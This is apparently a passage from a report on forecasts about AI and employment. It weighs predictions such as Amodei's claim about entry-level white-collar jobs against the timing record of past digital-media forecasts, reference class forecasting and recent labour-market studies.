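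The result also depended on treating each occupation as a single unit. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used survey data on the tasks individual workers did. They found that many people in "high-risk" occupations spent much of their time on work that was hard to automate, which lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk from 47% to 9%.

Later research has revised Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations even more than their total. They gave writers and illustrators about a 4% probability of automation because they thought creativity would be one of the last things computers learned to do. But *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) put writers among the occupations most exposed to language models, the technology behind chatbots. In this report's terms, Frey and Osborne made a sector error, and it came from a reasonable judgement about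 the computers of 2013.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American regulators had approved more than 700 AI tools for radiology. Yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in the field that year, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

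Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and was wrong about timing but not direction. Some programs came to match radiologists on particular kinds of scan. But his advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read the images. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, according to a study Mousa cites. They also talk to patients and other doctors, and cheaper, faster scans have led doctors to order more scans. If his advice is counted as a forecast that demand for radiologists would collapse, its timing ratio is at least 1 if he is allowed ten years and at least 2 if he is held to five.

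### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

The most quoted current forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the claim about entry-level jobs, with the same timeframe, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

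Eighteen months have passed since Amodei's interview. The minimum timing ratio is 1.5 if the event was due after one year and 0.3 if it was due after five, so the forecast remains unresolved until May 2030. Even then it will be awkward to score, because "could" gives no probability and no official statistics count entry-level white-collar jobs. The unemployment figure is much easier to check. American unemployment was 4.2% when he spoke, and 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work. Amodei sells the technology, and he also said he was speaking up so that governments would prepare. If they do, his forecast may become less accurate.

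Economists disagree by almost as much. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, and GDP by slightly more. He estimated that AI could affect tasks worth about 20% of the economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within the decade, or 4.6% of the economy. Multiplying that share by a cost saving of about 14% on those tasks gives the productivity gain.

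Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the music forecasts, estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. They thought that about two-thirds of American jobs were exposed to some automation, and that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs were exposed worldwide. In 2025 the bank's economists estimated that wide adoption would displace 6% to 7% of American workers, most of whom would find other work, and would raise unemployment by about half a percentage point during the transition.

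The two forecasts start from similar lists of tasks. They differ mainly over how much of the exposed work companies will hand to AI within a decade, and how much money that will save. Acemoglu took his 23% figure from a study of computer vision and his estimate of cost savings from early experiments with chatbots. Both sources predate AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so his estimates may now be too low. Goldman Sachs's forecast depends on companies first adopting AI, and Jupiter and Andersen Consulting misjudged adoption in their forecasts for music subscriptions and e-books.

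In 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and forecasters for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The typical respondent expected large advances in AI by 2030 but only modest changes in economic growth and employment. Economists expected that if AI overtook people at most kinds of work by 2030, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050, with roughly half of the fall due to AI. Even assuming such rapid progress, they expected far slower job losses than Amodei. Economists may be right that companies change slowly, but their experience comes entirely from technologies that could do much less than the AI in this scenario.

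### What employment data show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, provides the strongest evidence of harm to jobs. It uses monthly records covering millions of workers up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. After ChatGPT's release, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The number of software developers of that age fell nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

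Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would also have hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing workers within the same company, so that a firm's general troubles affected both groups. The result also held when they left out technology firms. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, and held up where they used it as an assistant. AI is therefore a plausible cause but not a proven one, since the decline began when few companies were using AI much. The 13% is a relative figure that combines falling employment in exposed jobs with rising employment in others, so it does not mean that 13% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them.

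*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalists, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records. They compared workers who had started using chatbots with similar workers who had not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, too little for most employers to cut staff. But the records end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

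*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It measured what share of workers would have to change occupation for the current mix of jobs to match an earlier one. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it did in a similar period after the internet spread in the 1990s, and part of that change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

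The Yale and Stanford findings can both be true. People aged 22 to 25 make up roughly a twelfth of American workers. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall affects about 0.2% of the workforce, which would barely change a measure of the whole job market. Losses on the scale Amodei describes would be visible in a national index, so the Yale figures show that nothing of that size had happened by the autumn of 2025.

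In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published *Labor market impacts of AI*, which ranked occupations by how much people used the company's AI for their tasks. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, a result that only just reached statistical significance. This is close to the Stanford finding, which came from different data, and suggests that companies have reduced hiring more than they have dismissed people. Amodei runs Anthropic, so its economists had no obvious reason to play down his forecast.

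### From coding to finished software

Programming is the occupation where AI has advanced furthest, so it offers an early test of whether faster work leads to fewer workers. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so people were not using much more software.

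The first two figures can both be right, because writing code is only part of the work of a release. If coding takes 36% of the time and designing, testing and reviewing take the other 64%, making coding 2.8 times as fast cuts its share of the original time to about 13%. A release then takes 77% as long as before, and the same team can produce about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more unless the other stages also sped up. The real split is unknown, and this limit may not last, because AI is starting to help with testing and review too.

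*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports on 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes submitted per developer doubled, and the share that the company had to undo did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can raise the output of code without an obvious loss of quality. It does not show that customers got twice as much useful software, which matters more to an employer deciding how many programmers to keep.

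### Why AI exposure is not job loss

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. They did not forecast how many workers would lose their jobs.

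The effect on employment depends partly on how much more of a product people buy when it becomes cheaper. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers who make one product, and AI halves the time they spend on 40% of their work. Each item then needs 20% less labour. Suppose the price also falls by 20%.

| Rise in sales after the price cut | Workers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| 12% | About 900 |
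| 25% | 1,000 |
| 56% | 1,250 |

Exposure is 40% in every row, but employment falls by a fifth in the first row and rises by a quarter in the last. Radiology has so far resembled the lower rows, because cheaper scans brought more patients. Freelance image-making looks more like the upper rows, since a small business that needs one logo will not buy more when logos get cheaper.

Several other things can weaken the link between what AI can do and how many jobs it replaces. Companies may not adopt the tools, like the many e-book buyers who did not adopt e-readers. Staff may have to spend some of the time saved checking the AI's work. The law may require a person to sign off the result. Employers may also give the freed time to tasks they had neglected. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave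 a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. The wording of the question seems to account for much of the 69-year gap, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, but the gap also shows how differently people think about tasks and jobs.

Exposure can also understate job losses. A journalist who interviews councillors and attends court hearings may have few tasks that AI can do, but the job can still disappear if the journalist's website depends on readers from Google and Google answers their questions without sending them on. Small publishers have lost 60% of their search traffic in two years, and no measure of their reporters' tasks would have predicted that loss.

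## How far the media record applies to AI

It is too early to score most forecasts about AI and jobs, but forecasters can adjust them based on how similar forecasts turned out. Influential forecasts about digital media usually came true late, with a median timing ratio of 1.4 to 1.6, and were sometimes wrong about the industry. Whether that record should change anyone's view of an AI forecast depends on how similar the two kinds of forecast are.

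### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for making this kind of adjustment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea behind it in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned it into a working method. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is large enough to give meaningful statistics and similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison. The forecaster then finds the average and spread of those projects' results, and finally places the new project within that spread. This usually means moving the original estimate towards the average and widening the range around it.

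Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost on average 44.7% more than planned, after inflation. Planners who expect a new line to cost $1 billion should start from about $1.45 billion, and change that figure only if they have evidence that their line differs from the others.

Kahneman learned the value of this while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. His team's estimates of the time needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it in his own estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later, which gives a timing ratio of at least 3.2. Schools hardly used the curriculum.

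Flyvbjerg argues that basing forecasts on the outcomes of similar past projects avoids both honest optimism and deliberate exaggeration, and the British government adopted this method for large transport projects in 2004. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the correction should be especially large where forecasters' own predictions are unreliable, as they are for new technology. But Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past.

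### How the choice of class can decide the answer

Any forecast can be compared with many classes of past forecasts. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs is about digital technology, employment and AI. The media forecasts suggest that his forecast is too early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for newspapers and printing suggest the opposite, because they greatly underestimated how many jobs those industries would lose.

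The record of earlier forecasts about AI itself is mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an analysis of 95 AI predictions made before 2015, many of which put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Predictions of that kind made before 1990 were wrong. More recently, experts have repeatedly moved their dates earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart.

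Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event's probability can change with how we classify it, and that this is a problem for every major interpretation of probability. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that choosing a class requires an existing idea of which events are similar, so the method still depends on the forecaster's judgement, which it was meant to exclude. The results from the media record also depend on which forecasts are included. Leaving out Forrester's raises the median timing ratio to at least 2.0.

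In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman suggested using several reference classes. If they give similar forecasts, the answer is probably about right. If not, the forecaster needs to think harder. The forecasts for AI differ, so it is worth checking each claimed similarity and difference separately.

### The case for using the media record

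Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity more than with media, but much of their reasoning applies to media too. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations, laws and norms then change to make good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later steps set the pace, so they expect the largest effects to take decades even if AI itself advances quickly. Music subscriptions fit this account. The services existed by 2001 but did not earn a billion dollars a year in the US until 2015.

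Media forecasters often underestimated how long law and contracts would take. In *What's Past is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), a panel discussion of file sharing and AI, the consultant Bill Rosenblatt compared how long the law took to settle after each disruptive music technology. It took 11 years for file sharing, from Napster's launch to the court-ordered closure of LimeWire in 2010, and longer for every other technology. At the same pace, the law on AI would settle in late 2033, 11 years after ChatGPT's release.

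Licensing seems to be moving faster this time. Howie Singer, who spent 15 years at Warner Music, told the same panel that labels are more willing to make deals now because streaming growth is slowing and they remember what Napster cost them. Warner's quick settlement with Suno supports his view. *Napster's lessons for the AI age* (Bennett Institute for Public Policy, 2024) summarises a similar argument by Verity Harding, who urged both sides to avoid repeating the music industry's "lost decade" of lawsuits and missed opportunities.

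Copyright matters much less to an accountant than to a songwriter. In most offices, the obstacles to AI are professional licences, liability and the need to check the work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, points out that one invented citation can get a legal brief thrown out of court. A model that is right 99% of the time may still need someone to check everything it produces. These are good reasons to expect firms to be slow to replace whole professions, but weaker reasons to expect junior jobs to be safe, because a senior lawyer can check and sign an AI's draft much as she would a trainee's. Firms can also stop hiring trainees without any change in the law.

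Early growth is misleading in AI, as it was in e-books. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to gain the next 100 million, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give another reason for caution. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

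Those figures are now old, and low early use can mislead as badly as fast early growth. The newsletter also reported that under 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its slower "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. After OpenAI made ChatGPT choose a model automatically, use of the thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this episode as evidence that people adopt new abilities slowly, but it is also evidence that a product change can quickly remove such a delay. E-book sales had stopped growing fast within five years of the Kindle's release, whereas Google's Gemini chatbot alone has now reached a billion users.

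The third similarity is that the way a business earns its money can spread the damage. For example, AI tracks can take a share of the royalties that streaming services pay out. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer for streaming services, told the panel that CDs did not work this way, because one artist's sale did not reduce what another artist was paid. Gary Greenstein, another lawyer, said labels can negotiate to leave AI music out of the royalty count, although nobody has settled how much AI a song must use to qualify as "AI music".

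Entry-level work can help fund training, much as classified ads helped fund newspaper reporting. Clients pay a law firm for a trainee's routine document review, and that income helps pay for the trainee's education. If AI does the review, the firm loses the income but will still need experienced lawyers in ten years. Tawil expects that firms could also hire fewer juniors because AI makes their expertise cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that in competitive fields such as law, both sides use their new productivity to do more work against each other, so the total amount of work may not fall.

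### The case against it

Several writers who compare AI with Napster also point out where the comparison fails. Vázquez, who was a lawyer at Virgin Music in the 1990s, observes in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* (2025) that Napster threatened how companies sold music, whereas AI threatens the creation of music. Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, told the 2025 panel that file sharing only moved existing songs and had a single use, while AI makes new things and has thousands of uses. Bridy's employer is defending lawsuits over AI training, so she has an interest in distinguishing the two, but she is plainly right on this point.

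Peters (2025) is more hopeful. *The Past is Prologue* examines four moments when a new technology challenged the music industry and describes how the industry muted the disruption. But American recorded-music revenue, adjusted for inflation, is still at least a third below its 1999 peak, so the file-sharing case gives limited support to his optimism.

The difference between production and distribution matters most for jobs. Newspapers lost most of their jobs because advertisers left, and for nearly all of the decline no software could report the news. AI can cause the same indirect losses and also do some of the work itself, so the media record may understate the threat to jobs. Defenders of the comparison can reply that some production was already cheap before AI. Amateurs with cheap cameras have been posting videos on YouTube since 2005, and the site took two decades to win 15.8% of American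 television viewing.

Amodei expects AI to be more disruptive than past technologies mainly because it can do so many kinds of work. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI's "cognitive breadth" would affect finance, consulting, law and technology at the same time, according to the Miami Herald. While newspapers were shrinking, film production and internet publishing were hiring. Workers would have fewer places to go if all office industries shrank at once.

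So far the effects are broad but much smaller than he forecast. In an August 2026 update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Adoption is also uneven, and AI could affect every industry without reaching them all at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of working-age people using AI at over 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and under 10% in many poorer countries.

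AI also spreads over networks and devices that earlier media companies had to wait for. Video streaming needed fast connections, e-books needed a good e-reader, and music subscriptions needed smartphones. Anyone with a phone can use a new AI model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made adoption only slightly faster, because people still have to learn new habits and organisations have to change.

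The media record allows a rough test of how much missing equipment mattered. Six of its 22 timing ratios concern e-books, which were mostly delayed until the Kindle arrived. Excluding them lowers the median ratio from between 1.4 and 1.6 to between 1.2 and 1.4, so an event forecast to happen in five years would typically take six or seven years instead of seven or eight. This modest change supports Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate more than their critics'. The test is only partial because some of the remaining forecasts also depended on new equipment.

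Another difference is that AI keeps gaining abilities. A DVD did much the same thing in 2006 as in 2000, whereas a task that one AI model fails may be easy for the next. Tawil describes two tests from March 2026 with very different results. OpenAI's GDPval uses professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Expert judges compared work by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a human's on 220 of these tasks and rated it equal or better 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take a person several days, and the best system matched the human standard on only about 4% of them.

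Developers have released much stronger models since then, so neither score describes what AI can do now. The gap between the tests is still useful because long projects resemble a job more closely than a seven-hour task does, and they offer more chances for an early mistake to spoil later work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reliability has improved much more slowly than ability. But their case for slow change doesn't depend on AI remaining weak, because a better model still cannot hold a law licence or reorganise a hospital.

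The remaining difference is that AI may speed up its own development. No media case can test this, since technologies such as Napster did not help anyone invent their successors. Tawil reports that top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have almost entirely automated their own coding. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and that such AI would not remove obstacles outside the laboratory. But they admitted that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. If it does, the media forecasts will be a poor guide to how quickly AI's abilities grow, but they may remain a fair guide to how quickly customers and regulators respond.

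A 2021 forecast supports this distinction between abilities and effects. In his essay "What 2026 looks like", the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted how AI and its social effects would develop over the next five years. The Princeton newsletter calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says those about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Microsoft's e-book timeline was likewise much more accurate about devices than about buyers.

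### Adjusting a five-year forecast

Amodei's forecast appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025, so the event is due by May 2030 if he is allowed the full five years. Multiplying those five years by a media timing ratio of 1.4 gives seven years, which moves the date to May 2032.

The table does this for the spread of ratios in the media record. The last two columns divide each waiting time by two and by three, in case AI spreads that much faster than digital media did. The final row uses all 26 forecasts, counting the four without a useful ratio as failures.

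| Place in the media record | Timing ratio | Date at the media pace | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 0.3 | Late 2026 | Early 2026 | Late 2025 |
| A quarter of forecasts were faster | 1.0–1.3 | 2030–31 | 2027–28 | 2027 |
| Median | 1.4–1.6 | 2032–33 | 2028–29 | 2027–28 |
| A quarter of forecasts were slower | 2.4–2.8 | 2037–39 | 2031–32 | 2029–30 |
| Slowest | 8 | 2065 | 2045 | 2038 |
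| Share that would come true by May 2030 | | 19–31% | 50% | 65% |

The late 2025 and early 2026 dates in the top row have already passed without the event happening. Otherwise the result depends mainly on the assumed pace. At the media pace, fewer than a third of forecasts like Amodei's come true on time, but at three times that pace about two-thirds do.

The evidence for a faster pace comes mostly from surveys of how many people use AI. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the Princeton essay, quotes the essay's comparison with personal computers. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while 20% used PCs within three years, which makes AI adoption three times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC cost far more than a chatbot and that the comparison ignores how much people use either. Use at work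 is more relevant to jobs, but workers adopted generative AI only about as fast as they had adopted the PC, according to research by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming cited in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026).

Dividing the whole waiting time also counts AI's speed twice, because a timing ratio compares what happened with what the forecaster expected, and Amodei already expects AI to spread unusually fast. It would be more reasonable to apply the higher speed only to the delay beyond his five years. The media record implies a typical delay of two to three years. Cutting that to a half or a third moves the event only slightly, from 2032 or 2033 to 2031.

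All of these dates assume that the predicted event, such as the loss of half of entry-level jobs, will eventually happen. Seven of the 26 media forecasts got the direction of change wrong, and some of the rest may never come true. The record contains only one forecast about jobs, the BLS projection for print publishers. Most of the others concern sales, and a company can change what it buys faster than it can change its staff. The percentages are less precise than they look because the 22 ratios come from only six or seven separate developments.

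If the 11% fall in young workers' employment in the Stanford figures continued in a straight line, it would reach about 23% by May 2030, less than half the fall Amodei described. A fall of half would require employment in those occupations to drop by another 44% in under four years. The comparison is inexact because Stanford counts workers by age and Amodei was talking about entry-level jobs. Straight-line forecasts also failed badly for CDs, whose decline sped up after 2003.

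Amodei has since become less certain about the consequences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people may expand the remaining 10% until it fills their time. He then warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause serious disruption before new work appears. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind or found optimism more useful while Anthropic faced political pressure.

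### Electrification and office computers

Other past technologies point to even longer waits. According to Tawil, factories took more than 40 years to redesign their floors around electricity, and computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics. A 40-year wait from ChatGPT's release would end in 2062. Lichtenberg notes that banks cut few tellers when they first introduced cash machines, but teller employment fell sharply over the next two decades. These cases measure how long a change took, while timing ratios measure how wrong forecasters were, so it makes no sense to multiply Amodei's five years by these durations. Factories also had to buy new motors and often new buildings, whereas an office can try an AI model in an afternoon. Office computers are a closer comparison because they changed the same kind of work. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* argues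 that the small change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT fits that precedent, because computers and the internet also took decades to have their full effect at work. Some changes came faster. Tawil notes that weavers' pay and employment fell sharply once mechanised looms spread, because people did not buy enough extra cloth to keep all the weavers at work.

### Lists of exposed occupations

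Forrester misjudged which media industries would suffer partly because it ranked them largely by how easily people could copy their products. Lists of the occupations most exposed to AI also rank by a single factor, the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could do. They could therefore be wrong about which sectors will suffer, even if every task estimate is correct.

The lists also differ. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared eleven exposure measures across 22 broad groups of occupations, using rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Measures based on different samples of Anthropic's customers had correlations above 0.85 with one another. Their correlations with measures based on Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and a population survey ranged from 0.43 to 0.79. An occupation's rank thus depends partly on whose customers the researchers counted.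 No measure based on a company's users had a correlation above 0.33 with the number of Americans who work in each group. Adjusting for this mismatch shrank the link between exposure and slower job growth in BLS's projections for 2024–34 by nearly half.

A list of what AI could do is also an imperfect guide to what people use it for. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared several exposure indices with the observed use of Anthropic's AI in 756 occupations and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. The indices therefore account for just over a third to just under half of the variation in use between occupations, which is respectable for a rough guide. Even an accurate prediction of use would not show how many jobs will be lost.

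Exposed occupations have often been growing. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that, among 86 occupations, the most exposed in 2017 tended to gain a larger share of employment by 2023–24, with a correlation of 0.55. Most of that growth came before employers used generative AI, so it does not show that AI creates jobs. But anyone who reads the list as a forecast of decline is predicting that this trend will reverse. Similar forecasts have failed before. According to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, Michael Handel, a sociologist at BLS, checked 11 occupations that people had considered at risk from automation and found that employment rose in many of them between 2008 and 2018.

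*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) combined five exposure measures and found a correlation of 0.30 with wages, so better-paid occupations tend to be somewhat more exposed. Employers have more to gain from automating expensive work, but many well-paid professions require licences that prevent anyone else from doing it, and exposure scores don't include either effect.

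The media record suggests adding information about customers to AI forecasts, since readers' attachment to paper protected books and dependence on advertisers led to newspapers' decline. For an occupation, that means finding out who pays for the work, whether they would buy more at a lower price, and whether they want a person to do it. These facts are harder to collect than task lists, but even rough answers would have helped forecasters in 2000 predict what would happen to newspapers, whose dependence on advertising was public knowledge.

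Forecasts based on heavy early users can also be wrong about everyone else. PwC expected other readers to follow romance readers to e-books, but they did not. Programmers are the comparable group for AI. They have adopted it faster than almost anyone, and they can usually find out whether code works by running it. Accountants and managers often have no equally quick test. Tawil reports the view that AI's success at coding may be an aberration, but the GDPval results, which cover 44 occupations, are evidence against that view. AI can do many tasks in other professions well, but it is less clear that employers there will adopt it as quickly as software companies have.
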